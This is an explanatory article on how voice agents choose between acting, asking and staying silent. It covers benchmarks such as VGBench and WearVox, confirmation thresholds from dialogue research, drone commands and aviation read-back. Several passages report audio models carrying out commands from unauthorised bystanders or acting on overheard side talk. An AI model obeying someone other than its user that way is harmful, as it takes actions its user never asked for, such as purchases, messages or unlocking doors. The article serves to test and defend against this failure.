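Amazon has a separate defence against broadcasts. It stores acoustic fingerprints of advertisements, mostly its own, so that a device can recognise one and ignore it. If a live programme wakes many devices at once with the same audio, Amazon's servers detect the surge and signal the devices to stop. This is a sensible defence against another incident like the one in San Diego, but it can't help with a conversation in somebody's living room, which only that household's devices pick up.

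### When a bystander says the same words

Some newer voice agents need no wake word between requests, or listen throughout a conversation. Developers can add a separate filter to remove overheard speech, but many leave the model that chooses the tool calls to judge whether speech was meant for the agent. Recent tests suggest that this is unwise unless the model has been specially trained.

Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, built a test called VGBench to see whether models use the sound of a recording when they decide whether to act. For each of its 1,018 items, the model can stay silent, make a tool call or give an answer in words. The items are of three kinds:

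- In 395 side-talk recordings, one person says something to the assistant and something else to a person nearby. The model should respond only to the first.
- In 223 self-talk recordings, a person says something that resembles a command while planning, regretting, quoting or being sarcastic. The model should stay silent.
- In 400 speaker-switch cases, a user starts talking and then a command follows. In one version the same user gives the command from close by, and the model should carry it out. In the other a bystander gives it, in the same words, and the model should stay silent.

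The speaker-switch cases are the most informative because a model that uses only the words must treat both versions the same. They cover ten kinds of consequential action.

The models nearly always obeyed the bystander. Of the six that Zhang and colleagues tested without extra training, Kimi-Audio did best, staying silent for 14% of the bystander's commands. Even that overstates its performance, since it chose the right tool for only 53% of the real user's commands. Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96% of the user's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystander's. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, the figures were 80% and 7%.

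Gemini did better on self-talk, staying silent in 69% of cases, the highest score among the six. This makes sense because the words themselves often show that a person is musing or quoting someone. On side-talk, no untrained model got more than 41% right. Some models tended to act on the first remark, others on the last, and Step-Audio often responded to both.

Extra instructions and tools did not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues adapted three published methods that make a model reason about the audio or analyse it before answering. With the best of these, the model stayed silent in 6% of switched cases. One method raised Qwen3-Omni's silence on self-talk from 57% to 86%, largely by making the model too quiet in general. The model's side-talk score fell from 39% to 23%.

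#### What training changed

Training worked much better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on about 80% of the benchmark, plus examples of ordinary assistant tasks, and tested it on the rest. Before training, the model obeyed the bystander in all 80 of the held-out speaker-switch cases. Afterwards, it stayed silent in 73 of them (91.3%) and still chose the right tool every time the user gave the command. The rate at which it stayed silent during self-talk barely rose, from 50% to 52%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60%.

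It would be easy to read the 91.3% as the rate at which the trained model recognises a stranger's voice. The design doesn't support that, because three things change together when the bystander takes over. The voice is different, it sounds farther away, and a pause of 0.6 seconds comes before the command. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the cues separately, using the same 80 commands:

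| Who gives the command | Distance | Pause before the command | Trained model stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Near | None | 0% |
| User | Near | 0.6 seconds | 1% |
| User | Far | 0.6 seconds | 60% |
| Bystander | Near | None | 35% |
| Bystander | Near | 0.6 seconds | 50% |
| Bystander | Far | 0.6 seconds | 91% |

The model learned something about voices, since changing only the speaker raised how often it stayed silent from 1% to 50%. But distance mattered at least as much. A bystander next to the user, where a friend, child or colleague is likely to stand, could still get half or more of their commands carried out.

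The result also depended on the room acoustics. In a second set of recordings, with more consistent acoustics, the same trained model stayed silent for only 46% of the distant bystander's commands after a pause, and for 19% of the nearby bystander's. Zhang and colleagues then retrained the model with distance and pauses balanced, so that neither predicted the correct response. On the second set, the retrained model stayed silent for 96% of the distant bystander's commands after a pause and for between 69% and 85% of the nearby bystander's, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 90% to 83%.

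Other limits come from VGBench's rule for a correct answer, which is that the model obeys only the person who started the session, and only from close by. This is reasonable for glasses or earphones, but it would be a nuisance on a kitchen speaker, because the owner often calls out from across the room. The rule also doesn't separate whether a speaker is addressing the agent from whether they are authorised to command it. A bystander who says "send the message" may well be talking to the agent, and in that case silence is correct only because the bystander isn't authorised. So a high score doesn't show which of the two a model has learned to judge.

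The speaker-switch cases use eight synthetic voices, and the training and test cases were not separated by voice or sentence pattern. Performance with a real family could be considerably worse, so 91.3% is not a reliable estimate of the share of overheard commands that a trained agent would ignore at home.

### Side conversations picked up by smart glasses

Smart glasses make the problem harder because they pick up everyone the wearer talks to, wherever the wearer goes. For *WearVox*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,842 recordings through the microphones of AI glasses in places like offices, cafés, cars, parks and construction zones. The speakers were real people, in groups of two or three, acting out loosely scripted scenes.

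In the overheard-speech part of the test, Lin and colleagues mixed 582 pieces of side talk with 500 genuine commands, so a model that responded to everything would score about 46%. Kimi-Audio scored 47.0%, GPT-4o Audio 66.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.2%, or 91.4% when it reasoned before responding. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The scores are much better than those on VGBench, and the wording of the side talk is probably the main reason. Remarks to a friend in a café usually don't sound like instructions to a machine, so a model can often reject them from the words alone. GPT-5 reached 73.8% using only a transcript.

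Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test more directly by running the untrained Qwen3-Omni on both. The model stayed silent on about 97% of 58 WearVox recordings that called for silence, but on none of VGBench's 80 held-out switched commands. It was good at recognising talk that doesn't resemble a command, but failed to ignore commands from the wrong person. A developer who tested only on ordinary side talk would therefore be badly misled about how the model responds when a bystander says "delete that".

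Giving a model a second audio channel can help it handle side talk. Lin and colleagues built two versions of a model based on Llama 4 Scout. One received a single channel that combined the signals from the glasses' microphones. The other also received a separate channel from one of the microphones, which gave it more information about where a sound came from. The two-channel version scored 93.9% on side talk, against 85.4% for the single-channel version, so it made fewer than half as many errors. It also got more tool calls right, 63.9% against 58.5%.

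Reasoning before responding also helps, but it raised Gemini's average delay on the side-talk test from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds. That wait is acceptable before a payment, though it would be annoying when the user only wants to play a song.

An error rate of 6% is still high for a device that someone wears all day. Some of those errors are commands that the glasses missed, which the wearer can repeat. The others are side talk that the glasses acted on, and whether those matter depends on what the glasses can do without confirmation.

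### What Alexa can buy in late 2026, and what it asks first

Customers of Alexa+, the newer conversational version of Alexa, can place an order by saying "Buy [item] now", "Check out my cart" or "Reorder [product name]", according to Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*. Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?* explains that orders go to the account's default address and use its default payment settings.

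The basic protection is much the same as in 2017. If a customer says "Order" and names a product, Alexa puts a selection in the cart and then prompts the customer to place the order. Amazon's developer guide *商品のお勧めをデザインする* ("Designing product recommendations") shows the wording for a purchase that starts inside a third-party Alexa app. Alexa describes a board game, gives the total as twenty-one pounds, and asks, "Would you like to buy it?" It places the order when the customer says "Yes".

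This is a decent confirmation because it states the product and the full price and would expose a mistake in either, but it doesn't mention the address. A customer who has moved but not updated the default address could say yes to the right game at the right price and have it sent to the wrong home. Anyone in the room could also approve the purchase with a plain "yes", unless the household has restricted purchases to certain voices or turned on the optional code described in Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*.

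In October 2026, Amazon announced that its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, could handle more than 100 everyday actions. Customers can ask it to skip a subscription delivery, change how often a product arrives or update delivery instructions. *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) reports that these features are in the Amazon shopping app and on the desktop website. A customer using them therefore usually has a screen to check. Amazon doesn't say in its announcement which of these changes Alexa confirms before making them.

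The same assistant can also shop when the customer isn't there, and Amazon uses two different safeguards. With Scheduled Actions, such as restocking pet food every month, Alexa adds the items to the cart, and the customer reviews them and checks out. With automatic buying, the customer sets a price limit in advance, such as "Purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less", and Alexa can complete the purchase with the default payment method once the price is low enough.

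With automatic buying, the customer approves the purchase in advance, when making the request. If Alexa mishears a $15 limit as $50, the shirt may already be under the limit, and Alexa will buy it without asking a question that could reveal the error. The agent should therefore read the price limit back when the customer sets it. A price alert is safer because the customer approves the purchase after the price drops. In an example Amazon gave in May 2026, an Echo announces that a laptop has reached the target price, and the customer then asks Alexa to buy it.

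Mistaken travel bookings can be harder to undo than mistaken orders for goods. In October 2026, Amazon and the travel company eDreams ODIGEO announced that customers would be able to plan and book flights, hotels, trains and rental cars through Alexa+, including on Echo speakers. Wilmot (2026), in *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, reported that the service would arrive over the following weeks. After the dollhouse affair, Amazon could reassure customers that they could return physical products for free. But many cheap air tickets are non-refundable, so the household could lose the full fare if Alexa picks up a "yes" from the wrong person or from a conversation about something else.

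## How should an agent choose between acting and asking?

A voice agent that never asks before acting will sometimes buy a non-refundable ticket that nobody wanted, but confirming every command, even to turn on a light, will annoy its user. The right choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question causes. Engineers worked out how to weigh these factors decades ago, but many later speech systems considered only the likelihood of error.

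### Where the thresholds came from

The basic rule comes from research on pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) deals with machines that can decline to classify a doubtful pattern. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the best policy as declining whenever the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. Suppose a machine sorts letters by postcode, a misrouted letter costs one pound, and passing a letter to a clerk costs ten pence. The machine should give the clerk every letter it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

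An assistant can also ask its user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. A needless question bothered the user less than a needless appointment window, but a user who wanted the appointment preferred to have it immediately. Asking was therefore best in a middle range of probabilities, and LookOut did nothing below that range and acted above it.

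Users could set both thresholds themselves. Horvitz also pointed out that the thresholds should change with circumstances. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on weaker evidence.

Designers of telephone systems often settled for fixed cut-offs on the recogniser's confidence. RoomLine, a system that booked conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected anything below 0.3, confirmed explicitly up to 0.5 and implicitly up to 0.8, and accepted anything higher without checking (Bohus, 2007, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*). Such numbers often had little reasoning behind them. The manual for one commercial recogniser strongly advised developers to leave the rejection threshold at its default of 45 out of 100. A common rule of thumb treated a misunderstanding as twice as bad as a needless rejection,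 because the user would need at least one more turn to correct it.

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, replaced the rules of thumb with a statistical model, fitted to RoomLine's own calls, that relates the system's errors in each call to how well the call turned out. The designer can use the model to compare the harm of a wrongly understood item with the benefit of a correctly understood one, and then pick the threshold with the best predicted outcome. The threshold can differ from one point in the conversation to the next, which matters because a caller who only wants a room on Friday morning can ignore a mistaken request for a whiteboard, but not a mistaken day.

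Their method weighed accepting against rejecting but left out the effort of asking. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) added it and measured everything in syllables. The test system guided pedestrians around a virtual city. Mishearing the destination added about 262 syllables on average, while asking "An ATM?" and hearing "yes" took between four and five. By Skantze's figures, the system should accept a destination without asking only when it is at least 96% sure. But when a user said they could see a two-storey building, asking about it wasn't worthwhile at any level of confidence, because the remark did so little to narrow down the user's position.

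More elaborate systems tracked several possible meanings at once. In an example from Bohus, a flight-booking system hears "Boston" but gives it a probability of only 0.23, so it asks, "Did you say Boston?" The reply sounds like "no, no" followed by either "Austin" or "Aspen". The system then gives Aspen 0.42, Austin 0.23 and Boston 0.10. It says "from Aspen" and asks for the destination. When the caller answers "yes, to San Francisco", the probability of Aspen rises to 0.68. The system never treats an answer as certain, because it can mishear the answer too.

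Williams and Young's systems used these running probabilities to pick each question or confirmation by its expected reward, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) acknowledge in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* that computing the best policy exactly is impractical for such models, so designers have to approximate it.

Current voice agents have mostly dropped explicit estimates of how uncertain they are and how bad a mistake would be, so in this respect a 2026 agent can be cruder than RoomLine. Latif and colleagues point out that a language model usually goes straight from the spoken request to a tool call without making either estimate.

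### A threshold that rises with the stakes

Latif and colleagues want to restore the missing step as a separate decision layer. The language model proposes a tool call, and the layer decides whether to run it, wait for the speaker to finish, ask, or stay silent. They adapt Chow's rule to choose between acting and asking.

Let p be the probability that the proposed action is what an authorised user wanted. A correct action is worth G, a wrong one costs C, and a question costs the user an effort k. On average, acting is worth

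pG − (1 − p)C.

If the user's answer always settles the matter, asking is worth G − k. Acting is at least as good as asking when

p ≥ 1 − k/(G + C).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It takes this form because every question burdens the user by k but helps only when the agent would have been wrong. In those cases, the user avoids the loss C from the wrong action and gains G from the right one.

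With G = 1 and k = 0.3, the threshold is 0.85 for an action with C = 1 and 0.97 for one with C = 10. The agent should therefore ask if at least about one question in seven prevents a mistake when C = 1, or one in 37 when C = 10.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the harm from a wrong message is hard to measure in units of G. But the formula uses only the ratio of k to G + C, which a designer can often estimate roughly. If a question takes five seconds and recovering a misdirected payment takes two hours of phone calls, the agent should be more than 99.9% confident before acting without asking, even leaving out the money. No voice agent tested so far comes close to justifying that much confidence, so the agent should always ask before making a payment. The formula is most useful for actions with moderate stakes, such as returnable orders and messages to friends.

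If the three conditions for a correct action are independent, an agent that is 95% sure of each has a p of 0.857. That is just above the threshold at C = 1 and far below the one at C = 10. To reach 0.97, the agent would need to be about 99% sure of each condition.

Latif and colleagues use a second rule to decide whether a question is worth asking, because it is possible that nobody is talking to the agent. If M is the harm from ignoring a genuine request, asking is better than staying silent when the probability that someone is addressing the agent exceeds k/(G + M). With k = 0.3, G = 1 and M = 0.5, this threshold is 20%. It should be higher in practice, because k measures the effort of a user who wanted something, and a bystander may mind the interruption much more.

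### When the answer doesn't settle the matter

People sometimes answer vaguely or walk off. Latif and colleagues allow for this with a probability q that the question gets a usable answer, and assume that the agent otherwise stays silent. The threshold then becomes

1 − ((1 − q)(G + M) + k)/(G + C).

With q = 0.8 and M = 0.5, the confidence threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.85 to 0.70 for C = 1, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for C = 10. Asking is less useful when the question may go unanswered, so the agent should take more small risks, but it should still ask before nearly all the large ones.

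A failed question can also end worse than in silence. The user may say "yes" to a wrong address, and the agent then sends the parcel there. Latif and colleagues do not model this, but a small extension of their rule does. Let d be the question's catch rate. The agent pays k for every question, as before, but it now saves G + C only in a fraction d of the cases in which it was wrong. It should ask when

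(1 − p)d(G + C) > k.

Take p = 0.857, C = 10 and a catch rate of 0.9. Acting at once is worth 0.857 − 0.143 × 10, or about −0.57. The question improves on this by 0.143 × 0.9 × 11, or about 1.41, and costs 0.3, so asking is worth about 0.54. Wrong actions fall from 14.3% of requests to 1.4%. The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Policy | Average value | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −0.57 | 14.3% |
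| Ask, catch rate 1.0 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Ask, catch rate 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.4% |
| Ask, catch rate 0.6 | 0.07 | 5.7% |
| Ask, catch rate 0.3 | −0.40 | 10.0% |

When questions have a low catch rate, the agent should find another way to check instead of treating the extended rule as permission to skip them. A low catch rate makes asking less valuable compared with acting, but in the last row asking still loses 0.40 on average. With M = 0.5, that is hardly better than ignoring the request.

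#### How often people catch a mistake

RoomLine provides a good estimate of how often callers catch misheard words. Bohus examined 449 calls, including 279 explicit confirmations in which the system had the wrong value. Callers tried to correct 250 of them, or 90%. When the confirmation was implicit, they corrected only 111 of 229 errors straight away, or 48%.

Some of the errors that callers let pass were harmless. Of the 118 wrong implicit confirmations that they did not correct at once, they corrected 49 later, and 47 of those would have stopped them getting the room they needed. They left only 14 such errors uncorrected. This is mildly encouraging for high-stakes actions, since people seem to put more effort into the corrections that matter to them. But RoomLine callers could fix a mistake later in the call, and someone who has just approved a bank transfer may not get the chance.

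How a system shows what it heard strongly affects whether users correct its mistakes. Skantze's system echoed short fragments, such as "a red building", and carried on. Users failed to correct 82% of the wrong fragments. Many probably did not realise that the system was checking anything.

The agent also has to understand the correction. When RoomLine asked about a wrong value, callers gave a clear negative such as "no" in 72% of cases, but the recogniser picked one up in only 61%. Many of the other callers repeated the right value, so a system that listened only for "no" would have missed their corrections. In Ray and Barres's tests, current voice agents usually failed to fix a wrong value even after checking it. These low rates understate how often asking prevents harm, because an agent that hears "no" and gives up has failed to complete the task but hasn't sent money to the wrong person.

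#### Why the wrong speaker gets through

When an agent asks them to confirm, users can catch a high proportion of misheard words because they know what they said. A user who said "fifteen" and hears the agent repeat "fifty" knows the number is wrong and has a reason to object.

If a guest who isn't authorized to unlock the front door tells the agent to unlock it, asking the guest to confirm will almost never prevent the error, because the guest wants the door unlocked. Wording the question more clearly will not help.

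Asking for confirmation only partly protects against speech that nobody meant for the agent. A television will probably not answer the question, but the agent may mistake a nearby conversation for an answer, as happened in Portland.

An agent therefore needs a separate catch rate for each kind of error. Suppose that a third of its mistakes involve an unauthorised speaker, and that the question catches none of these but nine in ten of the rest. The overall catch rate is then 0.6, and the value of asking falls from 0.54 to 0.07, even though the question works as well as before on misheard words. The agent would do better to work on verifying who is speaking.

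### How the rule performed in tests

Latif and colleagues tested several versions of the decision layer, first in a simulation and then on recorded audio. One version applies the threshold formula directly. Another uses "fuzzy" rules, which work with graded judgements such as "probably addressed to the agent" and "hard to undo". One rule makes the agent ask when the speech was clearly meant for it, it is only moderately certain of the words, and the risk is high.

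#### The simulation

Each of the 200,000 test episodes was a single proposed action. In 30% the speech was not meant for the agent, in 10% the speaker was not authorised, and simulated noise determined how often the words were recognised correctly. Forty percent of the actions were high-risk (C = 10), and the rest had C = 1. Every policy received the same imperfect scores.

An agent that always acted was wrong 58.7% of the time. An agent that relied only on its confidence in the words, as older dialogue systems did, was wrong 14.0% of the time and obeyed more than a third of the speech not meant for it. Simple thresholds for speaker identity and whether speech was addressed to the agent reduced wrong actions to 1.4%. The agent also asked slightly fewer questions, so the gain came from better evidence rather than more questions.

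The simplest policy that accounted for risk performed best. It kept those thresholds and confirmed every high-risk action, scoring an average utility of 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the threshold formula and 0.45 for the tuned fuzzy rules. The scores are close because the policies behaved nearly the same way; the formula, for example, let the agent act without asking on fewer than 1% of high-risk requests.

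Confirming every high-risk action was no longer the best policy when Latif and colleagues raised the penalty for asking a question from 0.3 to 1, or when high-risk actions made up only 10% or 20% of requests. Tuned policies then did better, and the fuzzy one asked on 35% to 45% of requests instead of 62%. The result for rarer high-risk actions probably doesn't count against confirming them, because most of the score then depended on low-risk requests, and the policy of confirming every high-risk action handled those with fixed, untuned thresholds.

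The simulation overstates how well confirmation prevents wrong actions, because it counts no mistakes after the agent asks a question. That is the only reason the confirm-everything policy produced no wrong high-risk actions. Real users would say "yes" to some misheard orders.

Accounting for risk mattered most when the recogniser overstated its confidence. In that case, policies that ignored risk carried out about 7% of high-risk actions wrongly, while the tuned or calibrated policies that accounted for it stayed at or below 0.3%. This is a strong reason to build the harm of an error into the policy, even if the estimate of that harm is crude.

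#### Recorded audio

For the second test, Latif and colleagues used WearVox's smart-glasses recordings of side talk and genuine requests. They tuned the policies on 30% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The agent was Qwen2-Audio, an open model. A lookup table classed payments, messages and device control as high-risk.

| System | Side talk it acted on | Genuine requests it served | Recordings on which it asked |
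|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 41.2% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Model with the best prompt | 19.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
| Fuzzy rules, addressedness judged from the transcript | 21.6% | 83.0% | 31.2% |
| Fuzzy rules, addressedness judged from the audio | 7.9% | 84.6% | 33.4% |

With the decision layer, the agent acted on four-fifths less side talk and still served almost as many real requests. The layer also helped in the speaker-switch cases from VGBench, in which a bystander gives the command. The model alone stayed silent in 3.1% of these cases, and adding the fuzzy rules raised that to 65.8%.

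The drawback was that the agent asked a question on about a third of the recordings, and many of those questions went to people who had not been talking to it. The decision layers asked after 34% to 38% of the side talk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad it is to interrupt these people. If an interruption is as bad as a wrong low-risk action, the fuzzy rules do no better overall than the best prompt. The designer can make the agent ask less often. At an ask rate of 15%, it acted on 13.2% of side talk, still a third less than with the prompt.

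The recordings contain no answers to the agent's questions, so Latif and colleagues had to assume them. The figure of 84.6% of requests served assumes that every question to a real user succeeds, and it falls to 79.0% if only 80% do. The 7.9% figure excludes side talk that the agent would act on after asking about it. If the surrounding conversation supplied an accidental "yes" to one in ten of these questions, the total would rise to between 11% and 12%.

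Latif and colleagues tested the decision layer on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and much stronger agents are now available. A better model would probably need less help recognising side talk, although Gemini 3.8 Flash still obeyed most bystanders on VGBench. The relative results are more likely to carry over than the percentages. For example, when they removed the risk score and retuned the rules to ask as often as before, wrong high-risk actions rose fivefold on the recordings and 65-fold in the simulation.

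### Is a separate decision layer necessary?

Latif and colleagues cite tests of text agents in which the ability to abstain had little to do with the ability to complete tasks, which is evidence against the objection that larger models will learn when to hold back. They concede that training aimed directly at the problem works well. The model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ignored far more of the bystander's commands than the decision layer did. But that model had learned to reject one kind of speech. It did not weigh the consequences of the action, and it had no option to ask. Latif and colleagues would keep such a model and use its output in the decision layer as evidence about who is being addressed.

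That seems the right way to combine them, and it fits their other results. A small detector, trained only to judge whether speech was meant for the agent, reduced the share of side talk the agent acted on to 6.2%, or 4.1% when it could also use differences between the microphones. Critics could credit the detector rather than the architecture. Latif and colleagues reply that current agents have no step at which a detector could stop a tool call. Both points are fair, because the decision layer needs good evidence and some part of the system has to be able to act on that evidence.

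Companies could also object that they already confirm risky actions, which was the best policy in the simulation. However, the simulated agent also used evidence about who was speaking and whom they were addressing. If a company confirms purchases but otherwise trusts the transcript, speech from a television can still turn up the heating.

The most practical worry is that an agent like this will annoy its users. Latif and colleagues take this seriously, partly because optimising only for expected utility in their simulation produced an agent that never acted and asked a question 78% of the time. They concluded that designers should limit the ask rate separately. It may also be wrong to give every question the same penalty, because the tenth question of the day can be worse than the first, and people tired of questions may stop listening to them.

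### When the delay is the danger

So far we have treated a confirmation question as a small nuisance, but for some commands it can be much worse. If someone shouts "stop" at a robot arm, the arm should stop immediately instead of asking whether it heard correctly.

The extended rule can include this. Let D be the harm that happens while the agent waits for an answer to a genuine command. The agent should then ask only when

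(1 − p)d(G + C) > k + pD.

With G = 1, k = 0.3 and a catch rate of 0.9, the action threshold changes as follows:

| Cost of wrongly obeying (C) | No harm from delay | D = 1 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

For the robot arm, a needless stop wastes a minute and a late one may injure someone, so the arm belongs near the top right of the table. It should stop if there is at least a 13% chance that somebody told it to. It should not wait for the end of the sentence, and it should usually stop for a stranger too, since a passer-by may be the first to see the danger.

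However, the word "stop" doesn't make a command safe. If a passenger says "stop" to a child and the car stops dead in the fast lane, the result is dangerous. The designer has to judge the effect of an action in the situation where the agent would take it.

#### Should a drone confirm "abort"?

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, say that it should. Their system lets one operator direct several drones by voice. A recogniser transcribes the order, and a small language model turns it into one of 13 commands with a target, such as "drone two" or "team red", and a confidence score. The software then goes through these rules in order:

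1. If the drone cannot carry out the command in its current state, such as landing when it is not flying, reject the command.
2. If the confidence is below a lower threshold, ask the operator to repeat the order.
3. If the target is missing or ambiguous, find out which drone the operator means.
4. If the command is critical, such as aborting the mission, ask for confirmation, however high the confidence.
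5. Otherwise, act if the confidence is above a higher threshold, and ask for confirmation if it is not.

The model must also lower its confidence by at least 0.1 whenever it corrects a word based on how it sounds, such as reading "drone tree" as "drone three".

Ameri and colleagues require confirmation for critical commands because their model can make serious mistakes even when it is confident. "Report" sounds like "abort", so a request for a status update could end a mission. The model also confused "abort" with "suspend". In ordinary speech both mean stopping, and an operator who says "halt" could want either. But "suspend" makes the drone hover in place, while "abort" makes it return or land.

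Their test gives good reason for caution. They ran 10,000 synthetic commands through the system, using 14 synthesised voices and 11 accents, and turned 5% of the harmless commands into critical ones. Even with repairs by sound, the system got both the command and the target right only 70% of the time with clean audio and 63% with noise. It wrongly executed critical commands at a rate of 7.4% with clean audio and 15.3% with noise. There was no operator to answer a confirmation, so the test doesn't show how many of these errors the fourth rule would catch.

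Asking the operator to confirm "abort" makes sense if the worst outcome is a lost mission, but much less sense if the drone is heading for a crowd. Ameri and colleagues measure how often the system wrongly executes critical commands, how often it wrongly executes other commands, and how often it interrupts the operator. These measures don't count genuine aborts that come too late, so a system that delayed every abort by five seconds could score perfectly on all three.

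A better design would split the command. If the drone probably heard "abort", it could hover at once and ask, "Abort the mission and return to base?" Hovering is easy to undo and is the right first step whether the operator meant "abort" or "suspend". The operator then has to confirm only the return or landing, which ends the mission. Similarly, when LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends such smaller but correct steps whenever a system is unsure.

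Hovering is not always safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, and a drone may be in danger, or endanger others, where it is. The designer has to choose the holding action for each critical command in advance, and also decide what the agent does if nobody answers. If a question about a payment goes unanswered, the agent should not make the payment. If a drone hears "abort" and then nothing more, it should not hover until its battery runs out, and flying home is probably the better guess.

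## What does read-back catch in aviation, and what does it miss?

Pilots and air traffic controllers have relied on read-back for decades, and researchers have used tapes of their conversations to count how often it fails. The procedure has four steps, shown here with an example from *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models judge read-backs.

1. The controller says the aircraft's call sign, which is its name on the radio, and gives the instruction: "Air France two one three, turn right heading two seven zero."
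2. The pilot repeats the instruction and the call sign.
3. The controller checks the repetition against the instruction. This is the hear-back.
4. If the pilot got something wrong, the controller corrects it and listens to a new read-back. Otherwise the controller usually moves on to the next aircraft.

If the controller says nothing, the pilot carries out the instruction as read back, so read-back is closer to implicit than to explicit confirmation.

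Correcting a read-back error can take more than one attempt. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from Kennedy Airport in New York. A controller told a pilot to cross runway "three one left", and the pilot read back "one three left". The controller repeated the whole instruction, and the pilot made the same mistake. The pilot got it right only after the controller singled out the runway and said its number twice.

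### What pilots must repeat

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, requires pilots to read back:

- route clearances
- any instruction to enter, cross, land on, take off from or hold short of a runway ("hold short" means stop before it)
- the runway in use, altimeter settings and transponder codes
- instructions about altitude, heading and speed

For other instructions, pilots may simply acknowledge, as long as the reply shows that they have understood and will comply.

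The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks less of pilots and puts more of the responsibility on controllers. Its manual suggests that pilots read back the numbers in altitude assignments and headings, according to *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009). Controllers must check that read-backs are correct and get a read-back for every hold-short instruction.

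These rules broadly match the risk of a mistake. An aircraft at the wrong altitude or on the wrong runway can hit another, while a pilot who mishears a wind report can still follow the clearance. Controllers apply the same principle informally. In 150 conversations between ground controllers and pilots at Kennedy, Chen and colleagues found that pilots regularly omitted "left" or "right" when reading back taxi instructions, and controllers accepted the omission. But pilots almost always read back hold-short instructions correctly.

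Controllers are also relaxed about read-backs of radio frequency changes, and may accept "See ya" as a reply. A pilot who dials the wrong frequency can usually return to the old one and ask. Even so, the Volpe Center's *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* recommends that pilots always read back both frequencies and hold-short instructions.

### How many errors controllers correct

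In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, led several studies for the FAA using air traffic control tapes. Former controllers and pilots listened to recordings of busy and moderately busy hours and noted when a pilot read back something different from what the controller had said.

The first study, *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993), used 47 hours of tape from en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) used about 48 hours from airport towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) used about 48 hours of communications with aircraft arriving at and leaving the area around an airport. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot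 Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of en route tape from 2016.

| Setting and year of study | Instructions | Faulty read-backs | Corrected by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 | 3,576 | 27 | 24 (89%) |
| Tower, 1994 | 8,444 | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Approach and departure, 1996 | 9,409 | 81 | 49 (60%) |
| En route, 2017 | 1,169 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
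| All four | 22,598 | 136 | 92 (68%) |

Pilots therefore made an error on about 0.6% of instructions, and controllers corrected about two-thirds of those errors. Roughly one instruction in 500 ended with an error that nobody corrected on the tape.

The catch rate was 86% en route but 61% in the two settings near airports. Controllers near airports gave more than twice as many instructions per hour as those in the 1993 en route study, which may partly explain the gap. The two en route studies included only 36 errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

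#### How far to trust the estimate

The catch rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Chen and colleagues cite a later study of approach control in which 6% of read-backs were wrong and controllers left 92% of the errors uncorrected. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006) found errors in 6.2% of 11,159 read-backs on a strict count and in 1.3% on a lenient one. Nearly two-thirds of the strict errors were omissions, such as saying "eight zero" without the word "heading". A controller who lets an omission like that pass hasn't necessarily missed a misunderstanding, so a high rate of uncorrected errors doesn't by itself show that hear-back fails.

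Cardosi's error rate may still be too low for today's busiest traffic. Prinzo and colleagues studied en route communications during busy periods with many international flights and found that 4.0% of 3,799 read-backs had an item substituted or transposed.

The catch rate also leaves out misunderstandings that the controller had no chance to hear. Near airports, pilots read back 60% of instructions in full and 26% in part. If a pilot misheard something and didn't read it back, the tape contains no error to count. One pilot read back the right frequency and then dialled the wrong one. So the catch rate for all misunderstandings is probably below 68%.

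Pilots cleared up many doubts themselves by asking controllers to repeat something. They did this 284 times across the four studies, about three times as often as controllers corrected a read-back. Not all of these requests prevented a mistake, but they suggest that asking when unsure does at least as much for safety as correcting read-backs.

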